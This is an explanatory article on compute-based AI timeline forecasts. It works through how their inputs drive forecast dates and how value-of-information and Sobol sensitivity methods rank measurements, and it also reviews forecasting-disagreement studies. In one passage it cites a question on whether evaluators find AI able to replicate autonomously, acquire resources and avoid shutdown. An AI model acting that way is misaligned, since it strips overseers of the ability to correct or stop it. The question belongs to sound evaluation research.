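# Which measurements would most narrow compute-based forecasts of AI timelines

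## How compute-based models arrive at a date

Compute-based timeline models estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a milestone, such as doing all the coding at an AI company or all the cognitive work in the economy. Each model combines an estimate of how much computing power ("compute") developers would need to train such an AI system with a projection of how quickly their training compute will grow to that amount. Researchers count compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations.

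The approach is older than modern machine learning. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Hans Moravec compared the operations per second of computers and the human brain in 1988 and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method around 2000 and arrived at the late 2020s. Compute is useful to track partly because it has a unit of measurement, unlike ideas. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, also pointed out in 2022 that many successful algorithms were decades old and worked well only once researchers had more compute.

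### Effective compute and the requirement

A count of raw FLOP understates progress, because better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations. The models therefore use effective compute: physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since a base year. If algorithms are ten times as efficient as in 2020, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 10²⁶. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, splits the quantity into three factors:

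effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

Since the factors multiply, their growth rates add when expressed in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. For example, according to Epoch AI's summary, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, the price of compute halves about every 2.5 years, and spending doubles every two years after 2025. Those rates are roughly 0.12, 0.12 and 0.15 OOMs a year, which add up to 0.39, or about 2.5x a year.

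The compute requirement is the effective compute at which a model assumes AI reaches the milestone. Modellers state it relative to the algorithms of a base year, for instance "10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms". Some modellers describe better algorithms as lowering the requirement and others as raising effective compute, but both methods give the same date.

The requirement rests on the large assumption that some finite amount of compute would have been enough with the ideas of the base year. Davidson explicitly assumes that experts in 2020 could have trained the system if given the compute and two to five years to experiment with it. He also lists what his framework omits, including training data as a separate input and the lag between developing an AI and deploying it. Someone who thinks the obstacle is a missing idea will reject the requirement altogether, and better data on growth will not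 change their mind.

### Distance divided by speed

Suppose developers still have D OOMs of effective compute to cover and effective compute grows by g OOMs a year. The time to arrival, in years, is

T = D / g

If the milestone is 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) away and progress is 1 OOM a year, reaching it takes 6 years. Forecasters use the equation in this simple form. Davidson first estimates takeoff time, the period between AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them, by dividing 4 OOMs by 0.5 OOMs a year, which gives 8 years. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* converts 6 to 16 OOMs of possible efficiency gains into 6 to 16 years of progress, on the grounds that effective compute has recently risen about tenfold a year.

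Differentiating the equation shows how far an error in each input moves the date:

∂T/∂D = 1/g  and  ∂T/∂g = −D/g²

In the example, an error of one OOM in the requirement moves the date by one year. A 20% error in the growth rate puts the date anywhere from 5 years (6/1.2) to 7.5 years (6/0.8) away. This range is lopsided, unlike the 1.2 years either way that the derivative alone would suggest, because T varies with the inverse of g. Overestimating growth therefore causes a larger error in the date than underestimating it by the same amount.

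The growth rate also determines how much the compute requirement affects the forecast date. The table applies the equation to a distance of 6 OOMs at three growth rates, with the 20% error applied to the number of OOMs per year.

| Growth of effective compute | OOMs a year | Years per OOM of requirement | Years to cover 6 OOMs | Range if growth is off by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x a year | 0.40 | 2.5 | 15.1 | 12.6 to 18.8 |
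| 10x a year | 1.00 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 to 7.5 |
| 12x a year | 1.08 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 4.6 to 6.9 |

Two forecasters who differ by 3 orders of magnitude on the compute requirement are about seven and a half years apart if effective compute grows 2.5x a year, but less than three years apart if it grows 12x. The slow rate is close to Cotra's assumptions, and the fast one is close to the inputs of recent models. In a 2025 review relayed in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, John Crox found that both Cotra and Davidson had underestimated yearly growth in effective compute. Correcting for this brings the forecast date closer and makes the old disagreement about the requirement matter less.

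The effect of a given percentage error in the growth rate is proportional to the remaining distance, D, while an error of one OOM in the requirement shifts the date by 1/g years however close the milestone is. With 2 OOMs left at 1 OOM a year, a 20% error in growth puts the milestone 1.7 to 2.5 years away instead of 2, while a one-OOM error in the requirement shifts the date by a year. Near the milestone, a better estimate of the requirement is therefore more valuable than a better estimate of growth.

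### The feedback from AI to AI research

Growth will not stay constant if AI does part of the research that produces better algorithms. Most models since 2023 include this feedback loop, and the most compact version is in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note by Thomas Kwa of METR (a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do). The automation fraction, f, is here the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do in place of people. Human researchers concentrate on the remaining 1 − f, so the labour on each remaining task rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). If AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice the labour.

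Research output rises by much less, because experiments also need compute. In Kwa's model, output R is

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where L is human labour, C is compute, and the exponents α and ζ set the returns to each. The middle of his ranges puts α at about 0.21. On that value, doubling labour raises research output by only about 16%, and multiplying labour by 100 raises it about 2.6-fold. An uplift in labour and an uplift in overall research progress are very different numbers, and a forecast that confuses them will come out far too early.

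Research output R then raises software efficiency S, which grows at a yearly rate of R × S^(−β). The diminishing-returns exponent β sets how much harder each further gain is to find. After a tenfold improvement in software efficiency, research output must have risen by a factor of 10^β to keep the growth rate steady. Kwa's range for β, 0.3 to 1, makes that anywhere from a doubling to a tenfold increase. Progress therefore speeds up only if automation and growing inputs raise research output fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding improvements.

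Davidson's initial takeoff estimate is 8 years. Modeling human investment more fully, with additional bottlenecks, lengthens it to about 12 years. Adding AI automation then shortens it to about 5, and the median falls to about 3 when he samples the uncertain inputs many times (a Monte Carlo simulation).

The feedback complicates the derivatives, but they are still useful. Because g now changes from year to year, the distance D is the sum of each year's growth up to arrival. If the growth rate depends only on the remaining distance to the milestone, adding an OOM to the requirement delays the fast final stretch without changing it, so the extra OOM has to be covered at today's rate. Under that simplification, 1/g at the current growth rate is still a reasonable first estimate of how many years an extra OOM adds.

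### Four models and their milestones

Cotra's biological anchors model forecasts when transformative AI, defined as AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, will arrive. She estimates the compute needed to train it from six comparisons with biology. The lowest anchor is about as much computation as a human brain performs from birth to age 32, with a median near 10²⁸ FLOP after her adjustments. The highest is the computation all nervous systems performed over evolution, near 10⁴¹ FLOP. Of the other four, one is based on the size of the human genome and three on training a roughly brain-sized neural network. Those three differ in how much experience is needed to determine whether a change to the network has helped. Cotra gives them 65% of the weight together and reserves 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low. The 13 orders of magnitude between the lowest and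 highest anchors would take 33 years to cover if compute grew 2.5x a year, and longer once growth met the ceilings she places on spending and hardware. Her calculation gave a median of 2052, which Epoch AI notes she rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) forecasts when AI could readily automate 100% of cognitive tasks, where "readily" means that organisations would find it profitable and could make the necessary changes within a year. The model keeps Cotra's distribution for the compute required, whose median is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms according to a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. It changes how effective compute grows, so that investment in research drives progress in algorithms and hardware, and AI automates some tasks before it can do all of them. Davidson models this partial automation with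 the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute AI needs to do all cognitive tasks than to do 20% of them. His best guess is 4 orders of magnitude, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. The model's median date was 2043, compared with 2053 for biological anchors by his estimate. Compute and algorithms have since grown faster than he expected, and AI Futures Project reports that the same model with updated data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

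The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, bases its compute requirement on METR's measurements of time horizon rather than on the brain. Time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI developer. The modellers relate past horizons to effective compute, extend the relationship, and find the effective compute at which the horizon reaches a length they judge sufficient for the milestone. Because that length is a judgement, the measurements remove only part of the guesswork. Later stages of the model cover "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, and continue to superintelligence. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel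 Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and an August 2026 update from the group describes its timelines as slightly shorter again. Changes to the model also move these dates. The December rebuild had made the group's median for full coding automation three to five years later, mostly because the modellers changed how they represent the automation of research.

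Kwa's model simplifies the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to 8 and dates the point at which AI can do more than 99% of AI research and development. It uses no time horizons. Instead, it ties automation directly to effective compute E:

f / (1 − f) = (E / E½)^v

Here E½ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation increases with more compute. Kwa conservatively assumed that f approaches 100% without reaching it, and that tasks AI cannot do slow the rest. The median date is in 2032.

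The equation alone gives a date within about a year of the full model's, even though the full model also includes the feedback, diminishing returns and a slowdown in compute growth after 2029. Kwa assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026, and that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. At the midpoints, the ratio f/(1 − f) has to rise from 0.6 to 99, a factor of 165, which requires 165^2.85 times as much effective compute, or 6.3 OOMs. His starting growth rates are 5x a year for software and 2.6x for compute, which together make 13x, or 1.11 OOMs, a year. At that rate, 6.3 OOMs take 5.7 years, which gives a date of late 2031.

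The same arithmetic shows why dates for different milestones are not directly comparable. With the same inputs but a milestone of 90% automation instead of 99%, Kwa's distance would be 3.4 OOMs and his date would be around the start of 2029, almost three years sooner. The milestones in the four models differ by more than that. An Automated Coder could exist while people still choose the experiments, and AI that does nearly all AI research might still be unable to do much of the work in law or medicine. Comparisons are more useful between forecasts of similar milestones. In the AI Futures Model, the closest milestone to Kwa's 99% is "Superhuman AI Researcher", which can fully automate AI research, and the closest to Davidson's 100% of cognitive tasks is "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", which matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

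## How to work out what a measurement would be worth

The worth of a measurement depends on how much the input affects the forecast date, how uncertain forecasters are about the input, and how much error the measurement would have. An input with a large effect on the date can still be a poor choice to measure if forecasters already know its value well, or if the best feasible study is too noisy to teach them much.

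Statisticians call this kind of calculation "value of information", and they do it before anyone collects data. When the aim is a good estimate of a single number, such as a date, *Value of Information* (2017) equates the value of new data with the expected reduction in variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so for a date its unit is years squared. The calculation has four steps:

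1. Run the model with the input at a low and a high plausible value, and record how far the date moves.
2. Decide how uncertain the input is, expressed as a standard deviation, and convert the movement into years per standard deviation.
3. Estimate the error of the best feasible measurement, in the same units as the input.
4. Compute how far the variance of the date would fall, on average, once the result is known.

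Modellers often publish the result of step 1 as a pair of dates, and the conversion in step 2 then depends on what they meant by "low" and "high". Suppose the date moves by 7.7 years between the low and high values of an input. If these values are the 10th and 90th percentiles of a normal distribution, they are 2.56 standard deviations apart, and one standard deviation of the input moves the date by 3 years. If they are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, they are 3.92 standard deviations apart, and one standard deviation moves the date by just under 2 years. Squaring these shifts gives the input's contribution to the variance, which is 9 years² in the first case and 3.9 years² in the second.

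### Learning an input exactly

The simplest case is a perfect measurement. Let Y be the forecast date and X the input. The first-order Sobol index, which takes its name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol', is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | X] is the average date when X has a known value and all the other inputs still vary. The numerator measures how much that average moves as X changes. It also equals the expected fall in variance from learning X, because total variance always splits into two parts:

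Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The last term is the variance that remains, on average, after someone learns X. Subtracting it from the total variance gives the numerator of the index, and *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019) gives the same rearrangement. An index of 0.3 therefore means that learning X exactly would remove 30% of the variance on average.

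For example, suppose T = D / g, where the distance D is either 4 or 8 OOMs and the growth rate g is either 0.5 or 1 OOM a year, with all four combinations equally likely.

| Distance | Growth of 0.5 | Growth of 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 OOMs | 8 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| 8 OOMs | 16 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| Average | 12 years | 6 years | 9 years |

The variance of the four times is 19 years². It falls to 4 if a forecaster learns that the distance is 4 OOMs, and to 16 if she learns that it is 8 OOMs. The average of these is 10, so learning the distance removes 9 of the 19 on average, an index of 47%. Learning growth instead gives the same index.

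The two first-order indices add up to 95%. The other 5% comes from an interaction, because halving growth adds more years when the distance is long. The total index includes an input's interactions. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) defines it as the average variance left in Y when every input except X is known, divided by Var(Y). In the example it is 10/19, or 53%, for each input. According to *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022), analysts usually rank inputs by the first-order index and use the total index to find those with no influence. An input whose total index is near zero is not worth measuring.

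Computing these indices usually requires running the model many times on specially structured inputs. Someone who has only a published file of past runs can still estimate first-order indices, and *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) addresses this task. A crude estimate takes a few lines of code that sort the runs by X, divide them into groups, average the date within each group, and divide the variance of those averages by the total variance of the date. Estimating total indices requires far more runs.

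### Allowing for measurement error

Real measurements have errors. Suppose that the input X has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, that the date depends on it linearly, and that the measurement adds an independent normal error with standard deviation τ. After seeing the result, a forecaster should move from her expected value toward the measured one by the fraction

k = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

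The variance of X then falls by the same fraction k. The expected fall in the variance of the date is therefore

(effect of one standard deviation of X, in years)² × σ² / (σ² + τ²)

When a measurement is perfect, τ is zero and the formula gives the numerator of the Sobol index. As the measurement gets noisier, τ grows and the formula's value approaches zero. The table shows the variance removed for an input that shifts the forecast by 3 years per standard deviation and for one that shifts it by 1.5 years.

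| Measurement error τ | Fraction k | Removed, 3-year input | Removed, 1.5-year input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 94% | 8.5 years² | 2.1 years² |
| 0.5σ | 80% | 7.2 years² | 1.8 years² |
| σ | 50% | 4.5 years² | 1.1 years² |
| 2σ | 20% | 1.8 years² | 0.45 years² |
| 4σ | 6% | 0.5 years² | 0.1 years² |

Measuring the 3-year input with an error of twice its standard deviation removes 9 × 1/5 = 1.8 years² of variance. Measuring the 1.5-year input with an error of half its standard deviation removes the same amount, 2.25 × 4/5 = 1.8 years². An input with half the effect can therefore be just as good a target, even though its Sobol index is a quarter as large.

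The two inputs tie only if each is measured once. Averaging four independent measurements halves the error, which raises the value to 4.5 years² for the 3-year input but only to 2.1 years² for the 1.5-year input, because measuring that input can never remove more than 2.25 years². If there is money for many measurements, the more influential input is the better choice.

A gain can look larger when it is stated as variance rather than standard deviation. A forecaster whose date has a standard deviation of 5 years has a variance of 25 years². Removing 1.8 years² of that variance lowers the standard deviation to 4.82 years, or by about two months. Even perfect knowledge of the input that contributes a standard deviation of 3 years would only lower the total to 4 years.

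The error in step 3 also has to include any mismatch between what researchers measure and the model's input. A trial might measure how much faster programmers finish coding tasks, while the model's input is the effect on research progress as a whole. If sampling noise is 0.5σ and the mismatch adds an error of σ, then τ² = 0.25σ² + σ² = 1.25σ² and k is 44%. An infinitely large trial would raise k only to 50%, because the mismatch would remain. In practice the mismatch error is a matter of judgement, and it is easy to leave out because no confidence interval includes it.

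The formula is only approximate when the date does not depend linearly on the input, so modellers can simulate the process instead. They draw a true value for the input, add a random error to get a simulated measurement, update the forecast, and record the new variance. The expected fall is the current variance minus the average new variance over many draws. An individual result may still increase the uncertainty, for instance by making a slow scenario plausible that the forecaster had almost dismissed.

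### One forecaster's uncertainty and the gap between two

Reducing each forecaster's uncertainty does not necessarily bring their forecasts closer together. Suppose two people's forecasts are ten years apart, but both people expect the same value for some input. Measuring that input precisely makes both of them more certain, but it moves both dates in the same direction by about the same amount, so the forecasts are still about ten years apart.

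A result can close a gap only if the two forecasters expect different values and would draw similar conclusions from it. Suppose six of the ten years come from different expectations about the input, and the forecasters agree on how uncertain the input is and how it affects the date. Each then moves the fraction k of the way to the measured value, so their difference over the input shrinks by that fraction whatever the result. A measurement with an error of half a standard deviation closes 4.8 of the ten years, and one with an error of two standard deviations closes 1.2. The remaining four years come from other parts of their models, so measuring this input will not affect them.

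Forecasters also often disagree about how to interpret a result. If a rapid rise in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete moves an early forecaster's date three years earlier, and a late forecaster doesn't move because they think such tasks have little to do with the milestone, the gap between them grows from ten years to thirteen. More confident forecasters also move less in response to the same measurement. If one person has half the standard deviation of another, and τ equals the less confident person's σ, the less confident person moves half of the way toward the result and the more confident one moves only a fifth.

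It therefore makes sense to ask both parties in advance what result they expect and what date they would give after each plausible result. The forum post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests a complementary exercise of putting one's own probabilities into another person's model. If a forecaster's inputs produce roughly her own date in her opponent's model, the two disagree mainly about inputs, and measurement can help. If they produce her opponent's date, the two disagree mostly about the model's structure.

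### What happened when forecasters scored questions this way

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, has applied both ideas in two projects. Both projects were about the risk of catastrophe from AI rather than when AI will arrive, so their numbers do not apply to timelines. However, the projects show what the method involves and how small the values can be.

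*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week exercise with 22 participants in April and May 2023. Eleven were skeptics, including nine "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). The other eleven were concerned about AI, and most of them worked on AI safety or related research. The organisers asked both groups to find questions, usually ones that would be resolved by 2030, whose answers would most change their estimates of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project produced about 250 ideas, from which the organisers selected 33 for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour.

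Rosenberg and colleagues measured a question's value to one person as the expected improvement in that person's log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the person gave to what actually happened. They calculated this from the question's probability of resolving "yes" and the person's risk estimates after a "yes" and after a "no". They reported it as a percentage of the value of learning the outcome itself. In one of their examples, someone starts with a 20% risk estimate and gives a question a 35% chance of "yes". This person would raise the estimate to 28% after a "yes" and lower it to 15.7% after a "no", so the question scores 2.1%. The Sobol formula gives a similar 2.2% for the same numbers.

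Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement with "value of discrimination", the expected fall in the distance between two people's forecasts. Across all 121 pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, the median value was highest for the question of whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can replicate autonomously, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median pair were 22.7 percentage points apart, and would be 30.3 points apart after a "yes" and 19.2 after a "no". Rosenberg and colleagues report an expected gap of 21.5 points, about 5% less than before, though their published probabilities give 21.7. Most of the convergence came from the concerned person becoming less worried if evaluators find nothing, rather than from both people moving toward the middle.

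A question's usefulness to one group often differed greatly from its usefulness for settling the dispute. Among questions with an answer by 2030, the most informative for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own risk estimates. That question also did the most to widen the expected gap between the groups, because skeptics would ignore the answer. The question of whether the compute needed for leading performance on a major benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a month ranked 29th of 37 for the concerned group and was worth almost nothing to the skeptics, but it came second for narrowing the gap. Both groups would interpret a "yes" in the same way, but their median probabilities for it were 15% and 2%.

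Some popular indicators scored zero for the median member of both groups. They included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year to 2030 and whether the government would require tests before deployment. But each group had only eleven people, so much of the ranking was noise. When the researchers resampled the participants, only a few questions stayed near the top.

A companion project, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), tested whether deliberate searching finds better questions. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about plausible events that would change their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters supplied the probabilities needed to score them. The researchers then compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular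 AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions with an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among questions for 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The highest-scoring question, about an ineffectual response to large-scale deaths caused by AI, was worth only 6.3% of the maximum, while the best platform question reached 0.3%. This suggests that it is useful to search for better questions, but that any single answer may be worth little. A direct measurement of an input to a timeline model might be worth more, because it bears much more directly on the forecast than an event in 2030 does on an outcome in 2100, but neither project tested this.

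All of these scores also rely on people predicting their own changes of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had run joint studies with their opponents, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. The FRI participants' predictions about themselves will be easier to judge once their questions resolve in 2030. Until then, a calculated reduction in disagreement is probably optimistic.

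### Where the calculation goes wrong

Tests that change one input at a time miss interactions between inputs. In the two-input example, a distance of 4 OOMs and growth of 1 OOM a year put the milestone 4 years away. Doubling the distance adds 4 years, and so does halving growth. Adding the two effects gives 12 years, but changing both inputs together gives 16. Sampling all the inputs at once avoids this problem. If a published analysis gives only one-at-a-time results, its figures depend on the starting point, and any estimate of a measurement's worth computed from them is rough.

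Each index also depends on the ranges the modeller chose for the inputs. For models in which the inputs' effects add up, *On the consistency of Sobol indices with respect to stochastic ordering* (2014) expresses an input's index through the ratio of the other inputs' variance to its own. If two inputs each contribute 9 years² of variance, both have an index of 50%. Doubling the assumed spread of one raises its contribution to 36 years² and its index to 80%. The other input's index falls to 20%, even though its own range hasn't changed. An overconfident modeller who sets too narrow a range for an important input can therefore make it look unimportant. A sensible precaution is to repeat the calculation with ranges from forecasters who disagree, and to distrust any ranking that changes.

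Correlation causes a different error. An index represents an input's own share of the variance only if the inputs are independent, as *Goal-oriented error estimation for the reduced basis method* (2013) states. Spending and algorithmic progress, for example, might have a correlation of 0.8 if larger budgets also pay for more experiments. If each adds one year per standard deviation, learning either one removes 90% of the variance from the pair. Their indices add up to 180%, but measuring the second input after the first removes only the remaining 10%.

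A correlation of −0.8 has the opposite effect. Each index is only 10%, but learning both inputs removes all the uncertainty. This can happen when researchers know the total growth of effective compute fairly well but not how much of it came from better algorithms, since overestimating one part means underestimating the other. When inputs are correlated, it is better to calculate the value of a set of measurements together, or to choose one measurement and then recompute the value of the rest.

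A very long tail can account for most of the variance in a forecast. Imagine a forecaster who gives 95% to a cluster of dates about 10 years away, with a standard deviation of 3 years, and 5% to a date a century later. The variance is 484 years², and the small chance of a long delay accounts for 475 of that. A measurement that showed exactly where in the cluster the date would fall would remove less than 2% of the variance, even if it settled every decision she faced. Forecasters who give some probability to "never" have no finite variance at all. A model that divides by growth can also have no finite variance if its distribution for growth extends to zero.

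One remedy is to use the interquartile range, the span of the middle half of the forecast, which is only about 4 years in this example. It ignores the tail, but it lacks the simple arithmetic of variance, and new information can widen it on average. The average absolute error around the median, another measure discussed in *Value of Information*, is less sensitive to the tail than variance, and new information cannot increase it on average.

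Another remedy is to use the logarithm of the years remaining. This lowers the tail's share of the variance in the example from 98% to about three-quarters and removes the interaction between distance and growth, because log T = log D − log g. Logarithms are especially useful for comparing forecasters who are very far apart. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answers were 2045 and 2450. On a log scale that starts in 2023, moving the earlier date ten years to 2035 is almost five times as large a change as moving the later one 50 years to 2400.

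Testing a model's parameters cannot show that its equations are wrong. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, the forecast dates shifted mainly because the model's structure changed. An index computed in the old model would have given that change no weight, because the structure was not one of the inputs.

Forecasters can cover part of this uncertainty by treating the choice of model as one more input. Suppose two models are equally credible, give average dates of 2032 and 2040, and each have a standard deviation of 4 years. The combined variance is 32 years², and half of it comes from not knowing which model is right. Measuring something that the two models predict differently could remove up to 16 years² of variance, more than a perfect measurement of the 3-year input would. The calculation still includes only models that someone has written down, so the true uncertainty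 is probably larger than calculated.

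## What the published sensitivity analyses found

Analysts have tested the main compute-based models by changing their inputs and recording how far the forecast date moves. The results are a starting point for judging which measurements would be most useful, but they are hard to compare. Some analysts changed one input at a time, while others changed a whole probability distribution. Analysts also often don't say how likely their low and high values are.

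### The compute requirement

Davidson tested the Full Takeoff Model by moving each input from a "conservative" value to an "aggressive" one while holding the others fixed. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the exercise as a "superficial sensitivity analysis". Davidson ranks seven inputs, starting with the most important:

1. The compute requirement for AI that can do all cognitive tasks.
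2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. The parallelisation penalty, which determines how much faster research goes when research effort doubles.
4. The returns to software research, meaning how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.
5. How much easier it is to automate AI research than the rest of the economy.
6. How strongly the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back research.
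7. How far AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer.

The ranking is for takeoff speed, the time between 20% and 100% automation. An input can affect the date of full automation differently. For example, a wider FLOP gap lengthens takeoff but makes full automation arrive earlier if the requirement stays the same.

In Davidson's best-guess scenario, full automation arrives in 2038 if it requires 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, in 2044 if it requires 10³⁶, and in 2050 if it requires 10³⁹. The date therefore moves by 12 years over six OOMs, an average of two years per OOM. Davidson also widened the FLOP gap from 3 to 6 OOMs across these scenarios, which partly offset the higher requirement. With a constant gap, the dates would be more than 12 years apart.

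The biological anchors model gives 2043, 2050 and 2062 for the same three requirements, a spread of 19 years. The Full Takeoff Model has a narrower spread partly because AI speeds up research before it can do every task. This speedup saves more time when the requirement is high, because more progress is needed to reach it. Someone who believes in this speedup should expect to learn less about the date from a better estimate of the requirement.

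When Davidson sampled all the inputs together, lowering the median compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP moved the median date from 2043 to 2034. The 80th percentile moved from 2070 to 2044, and the 10th percentile moved by less than three years, from late 2029 to 2027. Evidence for a low requirement would mostly rule out late dates, so it would reduce the forecast's variance much more than the nine-year change in the median suggests.

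The rate of software progress has a smaller effect. Davidson assumed that software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, although most measurements in specific fields show a doubling every one to two years. He estimates that assuming faster progress would make the forecast date two to five years earlier.

In Davidson's model, allowing AI to think for longer brings the forecast date forward by about five years. Under his best-guess assumptions, developers who had just trained AI that can do all cognitive tasks would have enough computing power to run about 10 trillion copies. They could instead train a smaller system earlier and use the spare computing power to give it more time on each problem. Davidson thinks this could reduce the computing power needed for training by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude. At two years per order of magnitude, that would bring the date forward by two to six years.

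The Direct Approach, another model from Epoch AI, derives the compute requirement from a test of whether a judge can tell AI-written scientific papers from human ones. One input is how much text the AI must produce before a judge identifies it. Another is the "slowdown factor", or how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal statistician. Epoch AI calls this factor perhaps the model's most subjective input and took its range from an internal poll.

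In May 2024, Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* varied these inputs in the interactive version, whose median date for transformative AI was 2033. Lowering the 10th and 90th percentiles of the slowdown factor from 6.6 and 433 to 5 and 100 moved the median to 2039, and an extreme range of 2 to 5 moved it to 2076. Making the required text ten times as long moved it to 2057. Changes in the other direction had little effect, because the model excludes requirements that past training runs have probably already met. Epoch AI's own write-up gives a median of 2029 rather than 2033, so the shifts are more informative than the dates.

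A tenfold change in the length of text moves the date by 24 years because it changes the compute requirement by far more than one OOM. In the scaling law that Epoch AI uses, the gap between an AI's predictions and the best possible predictions is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.154, provided developers divide compute optimally between network size and training data. The length of text a judge needs is inversely proportional to this gap, so ten times as much text requires 10^(1/0.154), or 10^6.5, times as much compute. Epoch AI then multiplies the requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, in OOMs, by five-sevenths because the test gives an upper bound. That leaves roughly 4.7 OOMs, which take a long time to cover once spending and algorithmic progress approach the model's limits.

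Epoch AI re-estimated the scaling law's exponent by refitting the law to data reconstructed from a published graph of about 400 training runs. The new exponent, −0.18, lowers the extra compute needed for ten times as much text from 6.5 to 5.6 OOMs before the adjustment. When Convergence Analysis put the new fit into a separate version of the model, the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. Rechecking existing measurements took fairly little effort and had about as much effect as the large change in requirement that Davidson tested.

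### Replacing assumed growth with observed growth

The original inputs to the Full Takeoff Model implied that effective compute would grow about 2.5x a year. Epoch AI's later data showed physical training compute growing 4-5x a year and algorithmic efficiency growing about 3x a year, which together imply that effective compute grows roughly 12x a year. An analyst reran the model in early 2025 to see how much difference this made.

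With the original inputs, the interactive model had predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. Updating only the growth rates brought this forward to late 2034. In orders of magnitude, 12x a year is 2.7 times as fast as 2.5x, so the simple equation T = D / g would have shortened the 18-year wait from 2022 to less than seven years. The actual change was probably smaller because the original model already included faster growth once investors noticed AI's potential and AI began to help with research. The analyst also entered the new growth rates cautiously.

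The analyst then based the requirement on AI systems from late 2024 instead of comparisons with the brain. These systems had an effective training compute of about 10²⁷ FLOP, and the analyst assumed they could automate 2.5% of AI research and development tasks. Keeping the original model's distance of 6 OOMs between 1% and 100% automation put the requirement at about 2 × 10³² FLOP, almost 4 OOMs below the original 10³⁶.

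The new requirement alone brought the date forward by about eight years, from 2040 to 2032, and faster growth alone brought it forward by about five. Together they brought it forward by only 11 years, to late 2028, because faster growth saves less time when the requirement is lower.

The 2.5% figure was a judgement, and the analyst thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. A precise value would have made little difference. Assuming 1% instead raises the requirement by 0.4 OOMs, to about 5 × 10³² FLOP, which adds between four and five months at a growth rate of 12x a year. The distance between partial and full automation has a larger effect. In an aggressive scenario, the analyst shortened it from 6 to 4.5 OOMs, a difference of about a year and five months at the same rate.

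The rerun suggests that even a rough observation of what current AI can do is valuable if it replaces an estimate based on the brain. After that change, refining the starting percentage is much less useful than finding out how quickly it rises with more compute. The late-2028 date is not very reliable in itself, since it depends on extrapolating from a guess about a few percent of tasks to 100%. The analyst's slowest scenario, which assumed less automation and slower growth, gave 2035.

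Both versions of the Full Takeoff Model use assumptions about how investors will respond to better AI. *GATE* (2025) describes an Epoch AI economic model that instead calculates investment, automation and growth together. Users can change the inputs in an interactive version, but Epoch AI warns that the numerical predictions are much less reliable than the general patterns. The software that solves the model can also make errors for some combinations of inputs, so if a small change to an input moved a date by several years, users would have to check that the shift was not an error. This makes GATE better suited to exploring scenarios than to ranking measurements.

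### Whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier

In the AI Futures Model, the most influential input appears to be the doubling difficulty growth factor. This is the ratio between the effort needed for one doubling of the time horizon and the effort needed for the doubling before it. If the first doubling takes x OOMs of effective compute and the factor is d, then n doublings take

x × (1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹) = x × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

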